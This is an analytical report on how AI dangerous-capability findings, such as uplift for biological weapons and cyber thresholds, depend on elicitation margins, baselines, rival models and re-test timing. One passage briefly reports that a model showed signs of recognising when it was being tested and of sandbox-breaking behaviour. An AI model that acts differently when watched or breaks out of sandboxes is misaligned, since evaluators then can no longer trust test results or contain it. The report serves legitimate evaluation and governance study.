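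Testers can build in a safety margin by making the danger threshold easier to reach. Davidson and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this in 2023. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and treated the threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks. A more explicit method is to estimate how much elicitation could raise the score before the next test, add that to the measured score, and check that the total stays below the danger threshold.

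In an invented example based on AISI's, testers set the danger level for Tern-4 at 50 per cent success on a suite of cyber tasks. The model scores 5 per cent with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million.

1. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings. The score rose by 25 points, so each doubling added about 5.4 points.
2. The testers expect that attackers will be able to afford four times as many tokens by the next test. That is two more doublings, or about 11 points.
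3. For better prompts, tools and scaffolds, they borrow the 8 points that METR gained on GPT-4.
4. The allowance is therefore 19 points, and 30 + 19 = 49 per cent.

Tern-4 passes by a single point. If the testers had used only the 2-million-token result of 5 per cent, adding the same 19-point margin would have given 24 per cent, which looks like a comfortable pass. But the margin would not have made up for stopping the test too early, because the unchanged model already scores 30 per cent with 50 million tokens.

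### Are margins just guesses?

The 8-point gain is open to doubt. METR measured it on an old model and on tasks that had little to do with hacking. Each of the two scores behind it also had an error of 6 points either way. If those errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points, and a 16-point gain would take Tern-4 to 57 per cent, which is a fail. Astra gained 36 points from a change of harness at the same reasoning setting, and a gain that large would make Tern-4 fail by a much wider margin. Davidson and colleagues did not know how far gains from several techniques add up, or whether there is a ceiling. Eli and Joel warned that *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, their early attempt to predict such gains, contained a lot of "guess-work".

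All this is fair, but a developer that leaves no margin is also guessing, because it assumes that nobody will improve on its testers' work. The evidence above makes that the least likely outcome. Testers can also measure part of the allowance. They can pay for longer runs to see the effect of a larger token budget, up to what they can afford, and they can try every scaffold that is already public. Only the allowance for techniques that nobody has invented yet has to be a guess, and testers should report it separately so that others can dispute it.

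The guesses can also improve. If the company keeps the March weights of Tern-4, its testers can run each year's best scaffold on them and measure how much the score rises. After a few years, the allowance would be based on a record of past gains, which could also inform how often to re-test. The allowance would still miss a sudden jump like Astra's.

When the answer depends on the guess, as it does at 49 per cent, OpenAI's practice seems right. The company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. The drawback is that strong models will seldom receive a finding of inability. A government that wants to use the finding as proof of compliance may dislike that, but its treaty partners have little reason to accept a pass by one point.

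### Who controls the tools and the budget

The size of the margin also depends on who holds the weights. If Tern-4 runs only on its company's servers, the company decides how long the model may work on an answer, which built-in tools it can use and whether customers may train it further. A finding can include those limits and remain relevant while the company keeps to them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers may need smaller buffers if they monitor how customers use a model and can stop a risky enhancement. If the company sees that a new scaffold gives Tern-4 worrying abilities, it can restrict access the same day.

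A company only partly controls how customers use its model, because a customer's scaffold runs on the customer's own computers and the company sees only the requests it receives. A cap on the length of each run also works better for some tasks than others. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed number of tokens among several short attempts worked best on medical and expert questions, and worst on tasks where the model has to build on earlier steps in a persistent environment. A cap might therefore hinder a long cyberattack but do little to limit advice.

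If the company publishes the weights, all these limits disappear. Anyone with suitable hardware can choose the tools, run the model for as long as they can pay for, and train it further. The company cannot withdraw the copies. A bad re-test result would warn governments about a model that other people already have, so the margin has to cover all the years in which somebody might still find the model useful, not just the months until the next test. Testers also need to include further training from the start, which requires the weights or equivalent access.

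Theft would immediately put a hosted model in the same position. A thief with a data centre could ignore Tern-4's limit of ten minutes per answer. A government relying on the finding would do well to ask for two results, one under the company's limits and one for the bare weights with the largest budget available to the testers. Comparing them would show how much the finding depends on the company keeping its weights secure.

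## Changing baselines and marginal uplift

A no-uplift finding compares what people can do with the system to what they can do without it. What they can do without it can change even if Tern-4 and the ways people use it stay the same, for instance when rival companies release better models or withdraw existing ones. Whether this affects the finding depends on the baseline the testers chose.

The comparison is a subtraction:

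> uplift = chance of success with the system and the baseline − chance of success with the baseline alone

In an invented example, a beginner has a 10 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools available in 2021, 18 per cent with the best other AI models available now, and 20 per cent with Tern-4. Tern-4 gives 10 points of uplift over the 2021 tools. Marginal uplift is measured against a baseline that includes the other AI models available at the time, and here it is 2 points. If the danger threshold is 5 points, Tern-4 exceeds it only when compared with the 2021 tools.

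The first term of the formula is the chance of success with both the system and the baseline, so the 2-point figure is correct only if somebody with Tern-4 and its rivals does no better than somebody with Tern-4 alone. If people who use all the models together succeed 27 per cent of the time, the marginal uplift is 9 points.

### Baselines fixed to a year

Some companies tie the baseline to a date. OpenAI measures its High level for biology and chemistry against the tools available in 2021, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same baseline for the second of three CBRN tiers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its older and broader safety policy, also gives 2021 as an example in its criteria for which dangers to track. A danger qualifies only if nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.

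Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later date. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-funded team that could use the model to do work which would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" can mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If those models gave our beginner a 13 per cent chance, Tern-4's uplift would be 7 points by Anthropic's date and 10 by OpenAI's. (The two thresholds also concern different users, so a real comparison would be less neat.)

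With a fixed baseline date, a rival's release cannot make Tern-4 look harmless, and testers can compare results obtained years apart. But nobody can now recruit a control group from 2021, and testers must also decide which tools to give the group that uses Tern-4. If that group gets only 2021 tools as well, the test misses whatever Tern-4 can do with newer ones, such as the cheap contract laboratory in the earlier example. If it gets everything available today, some of the measured gain comes from the new tools. OpenAI tests its models with the best scaffolds currently available, so its practice seems closer to the second option, at least for software.

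Fixed baselines also become less useful as they age. Once anyone can download a model that exceeds the uplift threshold measured against a 2021 baseline, nearly every new model will exceed it too. A government that had promised to allow no such model would then have to ban new models even though people already had equally capable ones on their laptops.

A baseline with no date can change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, OpenAI's first CBRN tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, and search engines now answer many questions with AI-written text.

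### Baselines that move with rivals

Other policies deliberately take competitors into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of thirteen AI developers and found that at least six refer, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond competitors' models. They do this in two ways, and the difference matters for anyone relying on a no-uplift finding.

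Under some companies' policies, a rival's release could turn a finding of danger into a finding of no uplift. Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and counted its "critical" threshold as met only if the threat would not occur without that particular model. Microsoft considered uplift beyond other available tools, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

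In other policies, rivals affect only the company's response to the finding. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements in an area if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back up that claim. Tern-4 would still count as High, because the threshold is set relative to 2021 whatever rivals do.

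The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no such clause, but when OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company said the *Preparedness Framework* remained its foundation for managing the most serious risks. The *Preparedness Framework* clause may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came near the critical cyber threshold.

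Anthropic's version relies on what it calls a marginal risk analysis, an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If the company concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by such an analysis, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how far the comparison influenced its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to press for regulation. If the analysis plays "a major role", the report needs approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If the analysis plays a smaller role, Anthropic must still provide the explanation but doesn't need the extra approval.

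A treaty partner should prefer policies that keep rival models out of the finding. It could then see that Tern-4 is dangerous by a stable measure and separately judge the reasons for releasing it anyway. If the finding already takes rival models into account, the partner sees only that Tern-4 passed.

### Why count other models at all?

In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made an early case for marginal measurement in AI, arguing that the relevant question about openly released models was how much risk they add beyond existing technology such as web search. In the running example, keeping Tern-4 off the market would lower a determined beginner's chance of success from 20 to 18 per cent. If safeguards on Tern-4 are expensive and block useful medical research, a 2-point reduction may not justify them.

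Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, which would rather not pause. But Williams and Freund, who work for a research institute, also think the collective action problem is real (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 2026). They at first took a rather negative view of the new policy, particularly because the company had dropped its earlier commitment to pause, but became more positive after a closer look.

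Other industries also measure marginal risk. European transport regulators use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. GAMAB allows no increase in risk, whereas AI companies talk about increases that are small or not "meaningful". It also uses the best existing practice as its baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has killed more people.

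They also say that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, since catastrophes are rare and their probability is hard to estimate. This is true when the baseline is far below the tested model. A trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, but about 6,000 to detect a rise from 18 to 20 per cent. If the true difference is 2 points, a trial needs about 19,000 people in each group to have the same chance of showing that it is below 3 points (one-sided test at the 5 per cent level). Gupta and colleagues' trial had fewer than 50 in each group. A claim of small marginal uplift will therefore usually rest on automated question sets and expert judgement, which are weaker evidence than trials of what people can do.

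### Everyone passes and the risk still rises

The main objection to marginal measurement is that small increases can add up to a large one. For example, five companies might release models one after another, each a little better than the last, with Tern-4 as the fifth.

| Release | Best chance before it | Chance with it | Marginal uplift | Uplift over 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
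| Second | 12% | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 14% | 16% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 16% | 18% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Tern-4 | 18% | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |

With a 5-point threshold and a moving baseline, all five releases pass. Every finding is accurate, yet the beginner's chance of success has doubled. With the baseline fixed at 2021, the third release fails. The Frontier Model Forum has called this problem "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to the frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter.

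Uplift can also be measured by removing one model while the other four remain available. Removing any of the first four changes nothing, because Tern-4 is better than all of them, while removing Tern-4 lowers the chance by 2 points. Measured this way, the five models' uplifts add up to 2 points, though together the models added 10.

Safeguards can also weaken suddenly. Williams and colleagues warn that one company's lax release could lead several others to relax their protections at once. Those companies may also misjudge the rival. Companies struggle to tell whether even their own models are over the threshold, and the rival may keep its safeguards secret. Overestimating its model or underestimating its safeguards would make lower protections look justified. In the running example, if the best rival actually gives 14 per cent instead of the supposed 18, Tern-4 has a marginal uplift of 6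 points and should have failed.

Defenders of marginal measurement can reply that nobody has to rely on it alone. Anthropic's policy commits the company to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August 2026 report covers both absolute and marginal risk. Reporting both makes the creep visible but doesn't stop it, and as Williams and Freund note, the reports still rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

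OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's limits how far it can lower them, but that limit depends on the laxest developer. If a company releases a dangerous model with almost no protection, OpenAI could in principle reduce its own safeguards to slightly more than that, provided it judged that this did not meaningfully increase overall risk. Most of the protection therefore comes from OpenAI's judgement about overall risk.

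Under its current policy, Anthropic may raise or lower its standards in response to rivals' behaviour. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with similarly capable models can make such arguments, it promises to match them or do better. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong commitments that it could weaken if rivals did not keep up, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if they do. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The current promises depend on information about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

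A cap on total uplift since a fixed year would stop the creep. In the table, a cap of 5 points would allow the first two releases and block the third. The third company would object that it added exactly as much uplift as each of the other two. The dispute would be worse between states, because the countries with the most advanced companies would have used up the allowance before others had built anything. I think a treaty would still do better with a fixed baseline than a moving one, but its parties would have to agree on who may use the rest of the allowance.

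### How quickly rivals catch up

How fast a moving baseline rises depends mainly on how long other developers take to match a leading model. For open-weight models, this delay is called the lag. Suppose a new hosted model gives 10 points more uplift than the best open-weight alternative, the open-weight lag is eight months, and the gap closes evenly. The marginal uplift falls to 5 points after four months and to zero after eight. A company whose model failed in January could therefore retest it unchanged in June and pass.

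A rising baseline mainly weakens findings that a model is dangerous. A finding of no uplift becomes easier to defend as rival models improve, unless users can combine them with the cleared model. If the baseline is fixed at 2021, how far rivals lag behind the model does not affect the finding, but it does affect how much good restricting the model does.

A lag estimated from hacking tasks should apply only to cyber findings, because a model gets much more feedback on an exploit than on laboratory advice. The developers of an open-weight model might also leave biology papers out of its training data, in which case it could catch up on cyber in six months and on biology much later. Even within cyber, an estimate based on small token budgets may miss a difference that appears only in long runs.

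### When a rival disappears

Baselines can also fall. If regulators took the third and fourth releases in the table off the market, the best remaining alternative would be the second, at 14 per cent. Tern-4's marginal uplift would then rise from 2 points to 6 and the finding would lapse, though neither Tern-4 nor its users had changed. The same would happen if the two companies behind those releases added effective safeguards. A government that had used the finding as proof of compliance would want to know whether another company's commercial decision could put the government in breach.

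Marginal-uplift findings can become circular when one company justifies a release by pointing to a second company's model and the second justifies its own by pointing to the first. Neither company wants to withdraw its model first, because the other would still be available. If they agreed to withdraw both, both findings would become invalid as soon as the agreement took effect.

Counting only open-weight models in the baseline avoids most of this. Companies can quickly withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall published weights, so an open-weight baseline rarely falls. An inspector can also download the weights and test them instead of guessing at a competitor's private safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies use open models for comparison when setting security measures, but it is less clear whether they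 can do so for other safety measures.

The strongest alternative may also be one that few people use. If only a quarter of attackers would find and manage to run the 18 per cent model, and the rest would use 2021 tools, their average chance without Tern-4 is 12 per cent. Tern-4, which is popular and easy to use, then adds 8 points instead of 2. The other attackers may not be that poorly equipped, but testers who assume that everybody uses the best rival will tend to understate uplift.

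### A control group that already uses AI

Trials with a no-AI control group have become harder to run because many people use chatbots every day and may not stop for a trial. If seven in ten members of the control group secretly use the best rival models and the rest use 2021 tools, the group will succeed about 15.6 per cent of the time (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 10). The success rate with Tern-4 is 20 per cent, so the measured uplift would be 4.4 points, below the 5-point threshold.

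The 4.4 figure is wrong for both questions, since the uplift is 10 points against 2021 tools and 2 points against today's models. It mostly reflects how many people in the control group broke the rules. Testers who know that share can correct for it, so they should at least log what the control group does. A better design uses three groups: one without AI, one with the other available models, and one with those models and Tern-4. Comparing the third group with the first shows how much all the AI adds together, and comparing it with the second shows Tern-4's marginal uplift. Even this design cannot remove what the no-AI group learned from chatbots in previous years, so that group only approximates people in 2021.

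### Weak apart, strong together

Williams and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jones and others on how people can combine two models with different abilities to do more harm than they could with either alone. Suppose Tern-5 and a rival model each raise a beginner's chance of success from 10 to 12 per cent, and using both raises it to 25 per cent. Testers who compare a group using Tern-5 and 2021 tools with a group using only 2021 tools find 2 points of uplift and clear Tern-5. The rival's testers do the same for their model. If both groups also have the rival, Tern-5 adds 13 points and fails.

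In this case, testing against the moving baseline reveals a danger that testing against the fixed one misses, as long as the people testing Tern-5 are also allowed to use the rival model. A company that only runs its own model on a set of questions and compares the score with a competitor's doesn't test what people can do with both models together.

If the rival comes out six months after the testers clear Tern-5, their finding was right when they signed it but lapses on the day of the rival's release. The company that makes Tern-5 has changed nothing and may have no reason to check whether the finding still holds. Re-testing every pair of models would be impractical, since 50 models make 1,225 pairs, but testers could check each new model in combination with the few strongest existing ones, particularly those that are strong where it is weak.

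## How long published findings have lasted

Companies and researchers have published judgements on weapons uplift since January 2024, which is long enough to see how quickly a new model makes an old judgement irrelevant. It is harder to see how long a finding stays true of the model tested, because hardly anyone retests old models.

### Two studies in January 2024

RAND and OpenAI published controlled studies of biological uplift within a week of each other. In RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 three-person teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to plan an attack. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Experts scored the plans on a 9-point scale.

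Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. With so few teams, the result is compatible with anything from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The experts rated no plan satisfactory. Three extra teams with different backgrounds scored far below and above the rest, which suggested that the people on a team mattered more than the model.

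One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to search engines. That model's result therefore partly reflected its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists got a version that did not refuse. On a 10-point scale, accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy. The same data and model could therefore have supported a different headline, although OpenAI did report "at most a mild uplift" rather than none.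 The model had no tools, and each session lasted five hours at most.

Summaries of the results left out some of the original qualifications. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and thinks both organisations may have overstated their results. The quoted wording gives no model, margin or date. The report itself says that attack planning was beyond the models tested and that the researchers had not measured by how much.

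General statements like this can stay in use after the evidence for them is out of date. In the same month, a US commission on biotechnology judged that language models did not significantly increase the risk at that time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quoted the commission with approval that December and reached a similar view of the models then available to the public.

### Crossing the first biological threshold

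In February 2025 Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Three months later it released Claude Opus 4 with those protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them, but its policy required ASL-3 for any model that the company could not show was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the lower level.

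One piece of evidence was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days, one group with basic internet resources and another that also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that Opus 4 raised performance 2.53-fold and treats this as enough to trigger ASL-3. Anthropic's account is more cautious, and groups this small leave a lot of room for chance.

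In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code, as High capability in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution.

In April 2025, OpenAI concluded that its models were approaching this level. It had built stronger models, and ChatGPT agent also had tools that the GPT-4 in the 2024 study lacked. *How to solve AI biosecurity* says that OpenAI had "reversed its own assessment", but OpenAI had not changed its mind about GPT-4.

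### The second threshold

Anthropic now calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its higher threshold, for novel weapons, CB-2. In the system cards it published with its strongest models in 2026, it treats those models as over CB-1 but not CB-2. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed the model below CB-2.

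On 26 May, two weeks before that card, Anthropic (2026) rewrote its threshold for novel weapons to better match the threat it had in mind. Its April verdict on Opus 4.7 and its June verdict on Mythos 5 were both "not reached", but they were based on slightly different thresholds. A foreign government that had relied on the April finding would need to know whether Opus 4.7 also falls below the new threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the change.

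Mythos 5.2 passed in November 2026. Anthropic had 32 people use it on two demanding research scenarios, and 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know what score would have changed it. That is a fair complaint, because the estimate nearly doubled in about two months and outsiders cannot tell how much further it could rise before the verdict changed.

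Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that the model's outputs suggested it might be being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### From High to Critical in cyber

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical.

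On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

The 7 August announcement repeated Sol's High rating, so Astra's rating did not reverse it. A finding that "Sol is not Critical" therefore remained valid, but a finding that "OpenAI's best model is not Critical" lapsed within weeks.

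### What overtook what

| Earlier judgement | Later judgement | Time between | Same system? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: no significant uplift (January 2024) | ChatGPT agent: High in biology and chemistry (July 2025) | 17½ months | No | New weights and tools |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7: no need for ASL-3 (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 as a precaution (May 2025) | 3 months | No | New weights |
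| GPT-5.6 Sol: High in cyber, not Critical (after April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra: Critical (September 2026) | Under 5 months | No | New weights |
| GPT-6 Astra: cannot rule out Critical (7 August 2026) | GPT-6 Astra: Critical (1 September 2026) | 25 days | Same name, possibly further trained | More testing |

The first three rows show how long a company could keep making the same claim about its newest model, not how long the claim stayed true of the older one. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 may still give no significant uplift, or a modern scaffold may have changed that, but nobody seems to have repeated the study to find out.

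The last row is the only one in which a company publicly judged the same model twice. The company first said it was unsure about Astra, and more testing settled the question. The first judgement had not cleared the model, so no clearance lapsed.

Companies have little reason to re-test a model they are about to withdraw, but an old model matters to a government as long as people can use it.

### The few second looks

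The best example of existing models being reassessed comes from RAND itself. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They concluded that all three could already guide a motivated user through recovering a live virus. All three were available in December 2024, when *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reassured readers about public models. Brent and McKelvey posted their first version six months later, in June 2025.

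The models had not changed between the two judgements in this case. Brent and McKelvey argued that earlier assessments had been wrong when made, because they assumed that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge (skills people learn by doing and cannot easily put into words). Their counterexample is a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training. They also listed the elements of a successful technical project that a model can describe in words.

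Their evidence comes from conversations with the models. They had no control group, and no beginner followed the instructions in a laboratory, so they showed that the models could explain the work but did not measure uplift over a search engine. They dispute the reasoning behind the earlier reassurance, but they did not re-run the experiment or test the older models in RAND's 2024 study.

Other researchers have tried new tests on old models. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes a virology test on which GPT-4o outscored 53 per cent of the experts who took it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in the 75th percentile. The experts answered only questions from their own specialities. A developer who had cleared either model with easier questions might want to reassess it, though this test was also only a set of questions.

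Anthropic has twice come close to reassessing a model. In October 2024 it admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated capabilities was low, and began to track such gaps. In May 2025 it said that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the ASL-3 protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. It kept the protections for later models, but does not seem to have given a final verdict on Opus 4.

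Changes to safeguards on a released model are easier to find. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026, two months after its system card. The company wanted fewer false alarms and still blocked virology and toxicology. The change may well have been harmless, but any safeguard finding from June applied to a much stricter filter. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are equally robust.

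SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, now tests safeguards by regularly running 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. The prompts, described in its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), range from harmless questions to topics that SecureBio thinks companies should restrict. SecureBio published the first month of results in November. Most scores stayed flat between 6 October and 5 November, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent in early November. A refusal score from October could therefore be out of date a month later, though the rise doesn't show that dangerous answers got through. The larger gap in the record is the lack of similar tracking of what old models can do with refusals removed and the latest scaffolds added.

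### Why careful trials describe old models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, is the most rigorous public study of uplift in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone worked without human guidance on five harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus.

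On the trial's main measure, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). On its own, this is weak evidence that AI gives no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

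Other results favored the AI group, which did better in four of the five tasks and had progressed further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A no-uplift finding would have to rest on the upper figure, which does not rule out an effect as large as the 2.53-fold gain reported for Opus 4, although the Opus 4 trial measured written plans and this one measured laboratory work.

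The trial is also relevant to Brent and McKelvey's argument. Participants had stronger models than the three from 2024, yet most still failed. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests watching someone do the work still matters. However, a motivated attacker might have more than eight weeks and use the models more skilfully.

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Participants got GPT-5 for about the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so the result is an average over a set of models that changed during the trial. By publication, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

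Other studies were similarly late, though the delay for the first three in the table has to be measured by the age of the models because the test dates are less clear.

| Work | Time runs from | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Models as of summer 2023 | 25 January 2024 | 5 to 8 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 study | Version of June 2023 | 31 January 2024 | 7½ months |
| Brent and McKelvey | Newest model, October 2024 | 12 June 2025 (final version 31 December) | 8 months (final version 14) |
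| Hong and colleagues | Last session, 22 August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | 6 months |
| OpenAI on Astra | Decision of the night before | 7 August 2026 | 1 day |

Much of the delay comes from the steps that make a trial trustworthy. Beginners need weeks to learn laboratory work, and each attempt at growing cells takes days. Hong's team did not tell the assessors which group each sample came from. Outside experts had to consider whether publishing the results was safe.

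A more conclusive trial would take longer. If AI really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect (two-sided test at the 5 per cent level). That is roughly four times as many as Hong's team had. In the same laboratory, four batches of 160 people would take 32 weeks. The last batch would start more than five months after the first and would probably use different models.

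*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that threshold assessments may be obsolete within months of publication. The results of a large trial can already be out of date for the best models on the day they are published.

Quicker tests can become too easy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public sets of biology questions saturated quickly, as models went from below expert level in early 2023 to near-perfect scores. A developer can't clear a new model with a test on which every recent model scores highly. This leaves expert judgement, as with Mythos 5.2. Such judgement is fast enough to inform a release but hard for an outsider to check.

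A late trial can still be useful to someone judging a newer system. If a new open-weight model does about as well as the mid-2025 models on a range of hard tests, the laboratory result gives some idea of what beginners could do with it. The comparison weakens as people get better at using AI, a change Hong and colleagues expect.

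## Calculating the interval between tests

Anyone relying on Tern-4's finding needs a date for the next test. Companies rarely re-test old models, so there is little published evidence to help set one. A government can still estimate the date from how fast capability grows or how often findings lapse.

### Counting doublings

Suppose Tern-4 can complete hacking tasks that take an expert two hours, and the danger threshold is tasks of eight hours. Its capability has to grow by a factor of four, so m = 4. This m is the safety margin written as a ratio. If capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months and reaches the threshold when 2^(t/d) = m. Solving for t gives the validity window, the time for which people can reasonably rely on the finding without a new test:

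> validity window = d × log₂(m)

Here log₂(m) is the number of doublings needed, which is 2 when m is 4. With a doubling time of four months, the window is eight months.

The next test has to start well before the window closes, because testing takes time and so does acting on a bad result, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting customers:

> longest interval between tests = d × log₂(m) − test time − response time

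If the test and the response take two months each, the interval is four months. Testers who start on 1 January must start again by 1 May, so that they finish by 1 July and the company has until 1 September to respond. The interval runs from the date the testers take their copy of the model, so a government that reads the first results on 1 March has only two months before the next test is due.

The interval depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) estimates how fast its time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, is growing. AISI does the same for cyber tasks at an 80 per cent success rate, and has calculated an 80 per cent figure from METR's data. The table gives the longest interval in months, again allowing two months each for the test and the response.

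| Doubling time | Where it comes from | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 2.4 | 8.9 | 21.8 |
| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 14.8 |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| 4 months | AISI, from METR's data since late 2024 | 0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
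| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | none | 1.8 | 7.6 |

With a doubling time of 89 days and m = 4, testers would have to start a new test before finishing the last one. With a doubling time of four months, a yearly test is enough only if the model is a factor of 16 below the threshold.

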